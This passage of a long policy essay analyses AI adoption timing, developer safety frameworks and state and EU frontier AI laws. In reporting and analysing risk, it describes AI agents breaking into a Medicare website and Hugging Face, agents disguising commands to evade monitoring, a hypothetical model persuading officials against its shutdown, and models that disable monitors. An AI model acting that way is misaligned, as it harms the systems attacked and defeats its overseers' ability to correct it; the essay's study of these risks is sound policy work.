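They also find that society should often adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Society also loses little by waiting briefly when the benefits are growing quickly, since most of them are still to come. Companies will usually adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

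Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gets a very different answer by instead assuming that people learn about a harm only by using the technology, and are more likely to notice it the more widely they use it. In his model, if people can reverse the adoption, they should adopt quickly, because that brings the benefits and reveals the harms sooner.

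This can be right even for a pessimist. With the earlier figures of 10 and 60, a release that taught people nothing would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger was below about 17 percent. If using the system for one period reveals the truth and the developer can then withdraw it, the limit rises to about 29 percent. Between those figures people should expect to lose in the first period, but what they learn is worth the loss. (The formula in Gans's draft would give 40 percent, because it has a minus sign where his own payoffs require a plus.)

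Gans also finds a reason for caution when adoption is irreversible, and the best choice is often to adopt the technology in only part of the economy at first. Suppose the chance of danger is 15 percent. Adopting everywhere is worth 2 and staying out for the first period is worth 1, but adopting first in about 57 percent of the economy is worth 3.4, because that gives a good chance of noticing the danger while limiting how much becomes permanent.

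A government could introduce an AI tutor in 57 percent of its schools, but a developer cannot limit published weights to part of the world. It can still release the model in stages, by offering it as a closed service for a few months before publishing the weights. That would reveal many accidents and some misuse, but not what people could do after removing the safeguards, which the developer would have to test separately.

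The better model depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess without real use. OpenAI's flattering update supports this view, since the company's tests missed a fault that users noticed within days. But testers can learn a good deal about whether a model helps people make biological weapons before its release, and waiting to learn this from real use would risk an outbreak. Gans wrote in early 2024 and thought that fears of catastrophe mostly concerned future systems.

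In both models, an absence of reported harm counts as evidence of safety, which is reasonable only if someone would notice the harm. OpenAI may have taken almost two months to discover that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare website, and during that time the lack of reports was no evidence that its agents were behaving well. If liability discourages developers from looking for harm, as Ramakrishnan fears, people will learn less from both time and use than either model assumes.

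Gans's column *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. Many governments already run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision. This approach suits a hiring tool better than an agent that can escape supervision.

### False alarms, delay and rules that stay

A regulator can mistakenly block a safe model or allow a dangerous one. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which ten are dangerous. A test catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe models, or about 50. Most of the models the regulator blocks using this test are therefore safe.

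The test may still be worth using. If each wrongly blocked model costs society $1 billion, the false alarms cost about $50 billion. If each dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage, the test prevents $900 billion. But if each would do only $5 billion of damage, the test prevents $45 billion, and the rule does more harm than good. A regulator could reduce the cost of false alarms by giving flagged models a second, more careful test instead of blocking them.

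Delaying a release can also do irreversible harm. Supporters of precaution point out that a developer can release a model's weights later if a delay turns out to be unnecessary, but can't take them back after release. However, if the model would have helped researchers find a treatment a year earlier, a later release doesn't help the patients who died in that year. Winter and Bullock blame the overregulation of nuclear power for air pollution that has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

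Nuclear power is an extreme comparison for a rule that delays a model's release by a month, but short delays can become long ones. Winter and Bullock warn that rules tend to persist and that changing approach later can be difficult and costly. American controls on encryption took most of a decade to remove and left behind software with weak encryption.

Option value therefore applies to laws as well as releases. In the two-period example, waiting and learning is worth 9 because the regulator allows the release once people know the system is safe. But the rule might stay in place anyway because officials are cautious or established companies lobby to keep it. If the chance of this exceeds one in nine, the unrecallable release is the better choice. A rule that expires unless lawmakers renew it reduces this risk, though lawmakers may renew it out of habit.

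### Resilience as an alternative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should focus on resilience instead of trying to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital with offline backups can survive a cyberattack whether the attacker used published weights, a stolen model or no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that limiting who may build AI would concentrate it in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone.

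In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that keeping an AI ability scarce would require more and more intrusive controls, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly after the first model has it. She would use the time before the ability becomes widespread, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare.

Resilience has a big advantage over a rule about releases, because it works against models from any country. It can also make a model that can't be recalled much less harmful, for example if companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders.

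The objection is that defences may take much longer to build than the buffer lasts. If open-weight models are four months behind and hospitals need two years to replace their software, the hospitals will be exposed for twenty months. A rule that delayed publication by six months would cut that to fourteen, provided the hospitals kept replacing their software at the same pace. If they put off the work because the danger seemed further away, the rule would only postpone the attacks.

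Resilience can also make a rule unnecessary. Suppose AI-assisted attacks would do $2 billion of damage a year, and a rule costing $500 million a year would halve it. The rule would save $1 billion a year, which is more than it costs. But if better defences costing $300 million a year had already cut the damage to $500 million, the rule would save only another $250 million, which is less than it costs. Lawmakers should therefore weigh a rule's cost against the harm it would prevent after cheaper measures are in place.

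Like rules, resilience has to be arranged in advance, with governments paying for the backups and DNA checks before anyone attacks. Developers have little commercial reason to pay for defences that protect everybody. Weil makes the same point about safety research, which he says needs prizes, subsidies or charity as well as liability.

### Choosing among rules in advance

| Rule | What it achieves | Main cost if the danger is not real | Main weakness |
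|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records and report | Helps people notice and trace harm | Staff time | Stops nothing directly |
| Allow independent audits | Checks the developer's claims | Fees and the risk of leaked secrets | Auditors may depend on the developer |
| Add safeguards if a test finds a danger | Puts precautions on the riskiest models | Testing | The test may be wrong or too late |
| Get approval before release | Lets a regulator stop a dangerous release | Delay for every model covered | The regulator has to judge a system with many uses |
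| Obey a ban | Prevents lawful use altogether | Loss of all the benefits | Hard to repeal, and the activity may move abroad |

Winter and Bullock would adopt the lighter duties now and keep the heavier ones in reserve. They want governments to avoid overregulation while building the ability to regulate well later, by hiring experts, collecting information, testing models and protecting whistleblowers. They would let governments spend almost unlimited money on this, which they think is trivial beside a change as large as the industrial revolution, but they would not accept measures that significantly hinder innovation.

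Some of the duties they favour are very light. By their account, an abandoned federal reporting proposal would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also distinguish between telling the public and telling a government office, which can receive trade secrets and security details that would be dangerous to publish.

They argue for starting early because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. A government that waited until the danger was obvious would probably be too late to respond proportionately, and might panic and regulate badly. They also argue that people who want stricter rules should support these measures in the meantime, because a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

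Audits cost more than reports, and it is hard to make auditors independent. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test frontier models. Some of these former employees may still own shares in the developers, and the organisations need the developers' permission to test anything. If the law gave auditors a right of access, they would no longer have to fear losing it, but any conflict of interest from shareholdings would remain.

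Winter and Bullock also favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified condition is met. A law might, for example, require a developer to restrict access to a model if tests show that it gives serious help with biological weapons. The rule imposes little burden if no model reaches that level. But somebody has to run the tests, and the condition has to apply before weights are published or, for agents that might escape, before the risky test begins.

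Approval is harder to justify for general-purpose models. Dries Buytaert writes on his blog, dri.es, that he once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software but no longer thinks it is the right approach. The agency approves a drug for particular uses, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by asking a narrower question than whether the model is safe, such as whether it makes a biological attack much easier.

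Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives another reason to be selective. Because the possible damage differs between sectors, a uniform rule will generally be too strict in some and too lax in others. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax the technology according to the harm it could do in each sector. If that is impractical, they think prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until people know more may help. Sector rules work for closed services and commercial products, but someone with published weights can ignore them in private.

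The case for preserving options has a gap. A government can keep more choices open by gathering information and hiring experts, but once a developer publishes dangerous weights, no one can withdraw them, however well officials understand the model. Winter and Bullock's own reasoning therefore seems to support giving government one stronger power, which is to delay the release of a model's weights for a short time when tests suggest that the model may be catastrophically dangerous.

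The two-period example suggests that a hold is worthwhile only if the regulator is likely to learn something during it, so the law should require testing to start at once and give the testers access to the model. The hold should end automatically after a fixed time unless the regulator publishes evidence for extending it, and the developer should be able to appeal. During the hold, the developer could keep offering the model as a closed service if that is safe enough, which would preserve most of the benefits and let people learn from its use.

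## How developers' safety frameworks select harms that cannot be remedied

AI companies already decide which harms to prepare for. Their safety frameworks are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have followed. The policies cover only a few risks, which some companies choose partly by whether the harm can be remedied.

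### From Meta's criteria to OpenAI's

Meta (2025) set out the test in its Frontier AI Framework of 3 February 2025. It limited the framework to risks that meet four criteria, one of which is that the outcome must be "instantaneous or irremediable". Ten weeks later OpenAI adopted nearly the same criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), credited Meta in a footnote and added a requirement that testers can measure the danger. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is:

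1. plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the AI to severe harm;
2. measurable, meaning that tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
3. severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars;
4. net new, meaning that people could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with older tools, such as those available in 2021;
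5. instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm immediately, or that it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Because of the "or", a harm fails the last criterion only if it is both gradual and remediable.

| | People can remedy it | Nobody can remedy it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A cyberattack stops a continent's banks, and engineers restore them within a week: passes | A chemical attack kills thousands in one night: passes |
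| Gradual | Fraudsters steal savings over ten years, and banks can refund them: fails | A new virus spreads around the world for a year: passes |

Immediate harms are worth preparing for even if people can repair them. If a cyberattack does all its damage in an hour, withdrawing the model afterwards will not reduce that damage, and few companies could pay for repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

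The word "irremediable" is harder to interpret. The reference to inevitable harm suggests that it describes damage nobody can stop once it has started. A series of deaths caused by a chatbot over ten years would then probably not meet the criterion, because the developer could fix the chatbot after the early deaths, provided someone noticed them. If the word meant only that nobody can undo the harm, every harm that killed thousands of people would meet the criterion, because death is permanent.

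None of the five criteria concerns whether anyone can recall the model. Meta planned to keep publishing weights when it wrote its version, yet the criteria are the same for closed models and those with published weights. The difference matters only at a later stage. OpenAI counts publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and says its tests should then include fine-tuning.

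The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives recall more importance. It argues that misuse of closed models for biological, chemical or cyber attacks is relatively low-stakes, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. Scott Alexander's case for waiting before restricting open weights also relies on the hope of an early warning, which would come too late if the first serious misuse started a pandemic.

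### What OpenAI chose to track

OpenAI selected three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and set two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

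OpenAI measures how much more its models help with biology than the tools available in 2021 did. It needs this fixed baseline to detect a cumulative increase in risk over many releases.

OpenAI describes self-improvement as "potentially irremediable", because AI that speeds up AI research could produce new dangers faster than people can find and control them. One sign of the Critical level would be a new generation of models about every four weeks, sustained for several months. If a careful evaluation took eight weeks, OpenAI would have built two more models by the time it finished testing one. But the company could still stop training, so the harm would be irremediable only if staff failed to notice the danger in time, chose not to stop, or had already lost control.

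Several other dangers are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting such thresholds for them. One is autonomous replication, in which a model survives and copies itself without human help. Such a model could be the hardest source of harm to recall, but OpenAI does not think it understands the threat well enough to track it fully. Another is nuclear weapons, whose harm is immediate and cannot be remedied. OpenAI says nobody can fully study how AI might help build a bomb without classified information. It adds that a builder would also need nuclear fuel and specialised equipment.

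Permanence alone therefore doesn't put a risk on OpenAI's main list. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company can't rely on defending only against attacks it can describe in detail. He thinks autonomy and replication were already close enough to deserve tracking. The requirement to measure a risk makes the policy easier to apply, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, but it can leave the company less prepared for dangers it understands poorly.

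### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework also tracked persuasion. Mowshowitz quotes its Critical threshold, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not make it a research category.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will deal with persuasion in other ways, including limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before release. In effect, OpenAI moved much of its work on persuasion from preventing harm to correcting it afterwards. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company,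 told Axios (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025) that the framework is meant for catastrophic risks and is only part of OpenAI's safety work.

OpenAI gave two reasons. It said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as ways to show where online content came from. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. There are at least three candidates:

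- Severity, because OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm.
- Measurability, because a safety researcher who defended the change to Goldman and Kahn said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release.
- Speed and remedy, which Mowshowitz considers the only technical explanation he could find in the rules.

It matters which criterion persuasion failed, because each calls for different evidence. If it failed on measurability, better tests could lead OpenAI to restore it. If it failed on severity, critics would need to show that it could kill thousands of people or do enormous economic damage. If it failed on speed and remedy, they would need to show that people could not recover from it. Until OpenAI explains its decision, outsiders cannot tell what would change it.

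Mowshowitz accepts that a company can reasonably leave a harm out of its safety framework if people can deal with it after it starts. He objects that persuasion may not be such a harm, because the people who ought to correct it could be persuaded not to. A sufficiently persuasive model might even convince its developers that it was not very persuasive. Entrenched power is similar in that it also damages the means of correction.

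How serious the problem is depends heavily on how persuasive the model is. Suppose nine officials can shut a model down by majority vote. If the model has an independent 20 percent chance of winning over each official, it has about a 2 percent chance of winning over a majority. If its chance with each official is 60 percent, its chance of winning over a majority is about 73 percent. Tripling its chance with each official therefore makes it more than 35 times as likely to prevent the shutdown. The officials would also influence one another, which could make a shutdown more or less likely.

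There is some evidence that people can recover from ordinary persuasion. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, so the same ability that spreads false beliefs can help to correct them. But this is weak evidence about a model that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and Mowshowitz's objection is strongest there. He is right that OpenAI should look for signs of this ability before release, since people might be unable to respond afterwards.

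OpenAI's alternative also works better for closed models than for open-weight ones. The company can investigate a propaganda campaign run through ChatGPT and close the accounts, but it can't see what people do with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released four months after dropping persuasion from the framework.

### Agreement across the industry

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Meta and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys members' policies and lists four features of risks that belong in a safety framework: a marginal increase in risk, large scale, a credible route to extreme harm, and effects that could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible". Meta has since replaced its policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps all four original criteria.

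| Document | Size of harm | Speed and remedy | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Large-scale and devastating | Instantaneous or irremediable | Cyber; chemical and biological |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Instantaneous or irremediable | Biological and chemical; cyber; self-improvement |
| Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; autonomous behaviour |
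| Meta, later version | Large-scale and devastating | Instantaneous or irremediable | Cyber, including mass scams; chemical and biological; loss of control |

The two descriptions use similar wording but set very different thresholds for the size of the harm. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage and injured nobody would be big enough for the Forum's description but not for OpenAI's. The Forum is also inconsistent about permanence. Its introduction describes the risks as "severe and irreversible", but its list of features also includes risks that qualify only because they are fast. It gives a better reason for including fast risks, which is that developers usually get too little warning to react.

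This agreement shows what the companies do, but it is not independent evidence that they have chosen well, because the Forum is describing policies its own members wrote, and OpenAI took its wording partly from Meta.

Meta now says that its framework excludes some catastrophic harms because they develop gradually or can be partly remedied. It handles those through other safety processes. Meta does not seem to apply this exclusion consistently, since the framework's list includes mass scams in which fraudsters may spend weeks gaining a victim's trust. Money can also compensate for much of the harm from these scams.

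Meta's new section on loss of control fits the criterion almost by definition, because it covers only cases in which people cannot feasibly regain control. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would not count, since OpenAI eventually stopped its agents. But Meta also looks for earlier failures, before control is permanently lost, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test or disables the software that monitors it. This is sensible, because a developer has to protect its ability to correct a model while it still has that ability.

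### OpenAI's plan to rewrite its framework

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that outside organisations will take part in the rewrite, and that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team that owned the framework.

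The attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in relying on thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that reserves its strongest safeguards for its most dangerous models has to guess which models those are before it finishes testing them. The attack also did far less damage than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires, and most of the damage was reversible. A company that looked only for severe harms that cannot be remedied could miss smaller ones that reveal the same fault.

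OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

OpenAI has since changed its practices. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, it says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before release. The first review therefore comes before release, the stage at which the agents attacked Hugging Face. But no replacement for the framework has come to light, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep "instantaneous or irremediable" or return persuasion to the list.

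### Policies that companies can change

OpenAI could remove persuasion from its framework without anyone else's permission because the framework is its own policy. An internal group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The company also has some freedom to decide what the policy covers. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

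The policy also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than its rival. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause points to a race to the bottom. The conditions make that less likely, but OpenAI decides whether it has met most of them. If the rival is careless, even weak safeguards may satisfy the last condition.

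Because companies can change their own policies without waiting for a legislature, Meta could add loss of control, and OpenAI could tighten its monitoring within weeks of the attack. But a company can weaken its policy just as quickly. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

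OpenAI also wrote the rules that now deal with persuasion. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the spec.

A company has less freedom over risks that outsiders specify. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The EU's voluntary code names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the new framework covers harmful manipulation, including election interference. If so, OpenAI has had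 to address in the new framework much of what it removed from the Preparedness Framework.

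## How frontier AI laws treat catastrophic and unrecallable harms

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, no American law specified what the framework had to cover. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish and follow one, and the European Union has its own rules for advanced models. Most of these duties apply before harm occurs. Only the EU's rules refer directly to whether a harm can be reversed, and even there reversibility matters less than one might expect.

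### One definition in three states

California acted first, with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)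 describes the three laws as sharing one template, so they usually have the same gaps.

The laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), most duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but only large ones face the law's civil penalties.

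A small company's published weights are as permanent as a large company's, so revenue doesn't affect whether a model can be recalled. It does affect whether a company can pay for the harm it causes. A developer with $400 million in revenue would probably struggle to pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of damages deters it less than a much larger one, yet under the revenue exemption the laws also require less of it. This may matter little for now, because few companies of that size can afford the computing needed to train a frontier model. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous enough to need another law.

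Frontier AI laws also don't cover most people who alter published weights. Someone who downloads a frontier model and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests does not become a frontier developer unless they use more than 10^26 operations themselves.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk in the same way as California. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

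1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

### Size and pathway

Whether a harm meets this definition depends largely on its size and how it is caused, not on whether anyone can undo it or withdraw the model. A few hypothetical cases illustrate this.

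| Event involving a frontier model | Large enough? | Listed pathway? | Can anyone undo the damage? | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives a terrorist expert help with a virus that kills 10,000 people | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unsupervised agents steal $1.2 billion, and banks refund it within a month | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| A faulty update to hospital software kills 1,000 people in one night | Yes | Probably not | No | Probably not |
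| A hacker directs it in an attack that destroys $5 billion of power equipment | Yes | Probably not | Mostly | Probably not |
| A chatbot causes 100 deaths a year, each in a different town | No | Probably not | No | No |

Irreversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a harm to qualify under these laws. The theft qualifies even though everyone gets their money back. The hospital deaths are permanent but probably don't qualify, because an accidental death is not murder and software that simply fails has not evaded anyone's control.

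Lawmakers have a good reason to require a single incident. When deaths are spread out, people can treat the early ones as a warning, and the company is more likely to be able to pay compensation. After a single disaster, there may be no later victims to save. The exact number of deaths is harder to justify. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but a harm that kills 51 people is no easier to correct than one that kills 101.

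Limiting the duty to specific pathways makes it manageable, because a developer can test whether its model helps with weapons but cannot test for every possible disaster. But the oversight condition creates a large gap. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack, checks the code and chooses the target is supervising the model, so the attack seems to fall outside the second pathway however much damage it does. People who download open-weight models to attack companies will often work this way. A court might decide that a criminal's supervision is not the "meaningful" kind the legislatures intended, but the laws don't specify whose oversight counts.

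### Public information and lawful government activity

All three laws exclude the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model). This sensibly leaves out textbook facts.

It is less clear whether the exclusion covers tailored help. Suppose a novice's cell cultures keep dying, and a model works out from her notes that she is storing one ingredient at the wrong temperature. The correct temperature may be in many published papers, but none of them contains a diagnosis of her mistake. A developer could argue that the information is already public, and a regulator could reply that a diagnosis is not substantially similar to a table of temperatures. The regulator would have the better argument, because the model's danger comes from giving help that people can't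 easily get elsewhere. No court appears to have decided the question.

The words "other than a foundation model" prevent a developer from excluding a risk just because a rival's open-weight model gives the same answer. Such exclusions would let small increases in risk add up unnoticed. The protection is incomplete, because a developer can still argue that its model does not materially contribute to a harm that people could cause with another model. A model's answer may also end up on an ordinary website, after which it is public information from another source.

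The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. They therefore don't cover a legal police or military programme that entrenches a president's power, and a president who controls the courts will have considerable influence over what is legal. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. There are good reasons not to let a state supervise national defence, but these exceptions mean the laws offer little protection against the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

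### Duties before and after harm

In its framework, a large frontier developer must explain how it decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. California requires developers to send summaries of those internal risks to its Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Covering internal use is an improvement on rules that begin at release, because the model chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released.

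None of the three laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Each developer sets its own limits and must then keep to them. A weak framework can therefore be lawful, although everyone can see that it is weak. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, and a large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The duty is the same for a chatbot and for downloadable weights, because the laws define deployment to include letting other people copy or modify a model. But the report is much less useful for weights. If outside scientists find a serious mistake in a report published on release day, the company can withdraw a chatbot, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

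California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". New York gives them 72 hours, starting once they have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, and Illinois has a similar rule. That wording makes it harder for developers to delay a report because they are still investigating, the reason OpenAI gave for its delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. All three states allow only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

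The definition of an incident leaves out some of the most useful warnings. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and a loss of control usually counts only on the same condition. Suppose someone steals the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon and posts them online. Within a day, the weights may be impossible to recall. But if nobody is hurt until the following year, this part of the definition requires no report until then, and the state loses time it could have used to warn laboratories or ask websites to remove the files.

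Two other kinds of incident count. The first is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The second is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so it could count only as deception. The agents did disguise some of their commands, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. It is therefore reasonable to argue that OpenAI had to report the attack because of the disguised commands, though not because of the break-in itself.

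The Medicare breach is an even weaker candidate. These laws also don't require a developer to notify the organisation its agent has attacked, so Services Australia would have learned nothing from a report to a Californian emergency agency.

### Audits, penalties and lawsuits

Only Illinois requires an independent audit every year. Under the text of the law, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties and assesses its internal controls, so a company that makes few commitments and keeps them could pass. This is narrower than the safety audit of frontier models that Morrison Foerster describes.

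The audit rules address part of Ramakrishnan's worry about auditors' independence. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff, but the law does not expressly disqualify a former employee of the developer who still owns its shares.

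The penalties are small. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly set the same limits as New York. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion saved $145 million by choosing a basic safety regime over a comprehensive one. Even at the maximum penalty, California's attorney general would have to prove more than 145 violations before the penalties exceeded the saving. The laws would not require the comprehensive regime unless the company had promised it, so penalizing broken promises can encourage a company to promise less.

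The fines may still matter because a violation would embarrass a company in front of customers, investors and juries. All three laws leave existing legal remedies in place, and New York and Illinois make clear that their laws don't give victims any new right to sue. Victims therefore still depend on existing kinds of lawsuits for compensation, though they can perhaps cite a company's failure to follow its framework as evidence.

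New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to a register than a licence, because the statement gives the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials do not judge whether its models are safe. In Illinois, a company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

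### What lawmakers removed

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers, before they began training a very large model, to have the ability to shut it down promptly. Supporters of open weights feared that no one could publish a model's weights under such a rule, because a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

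The final bill dealt with this by limiting the duty to what the developer controlled. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the developer's own copies of the model and any altered versions it still held. A company that had published its weights could have complied while thousands of other copies, which nobody could recall, kept running. The duty would have worked only for closed models, which providers can usually switch off anyway.

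But SB 1047 also dealt with copies outside the developer's control before they existed, when a rule could still make a difference. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor cheaply altered versions of it would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not release a model that did. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage caused in certain ways, or comparably grave harm. The law's weakness was the word "unreasonable", which left developers to guess how a court would interpret it after a disaster.

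Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller models proved just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later still uses a computing threshold, but it mostly replaces the bill's duty of care with disclosure requirements.

New York made a similar retreat. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required a report of the theft of a model's weights if the theft showed an increased risk of such harm, even if no one was hurt. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendments replaced the original safety protocol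 with a California-style framework. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law has lower fines and no whistleblower protections.

Hochul's complaint was fair, since a company needs to know what the law requires. But the duty to report theft was fairly specific and would have cost little. It was also one of the few provisions that addressed the point at which a model can no longer be recalled.

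### Reversibility in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems, such as hiring tools, separately from the general-purpose models inside them. Its heaviest duties for systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk. Under amendments made in July 2026, these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use to the Act's list of high-risk uses if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as those already listed.

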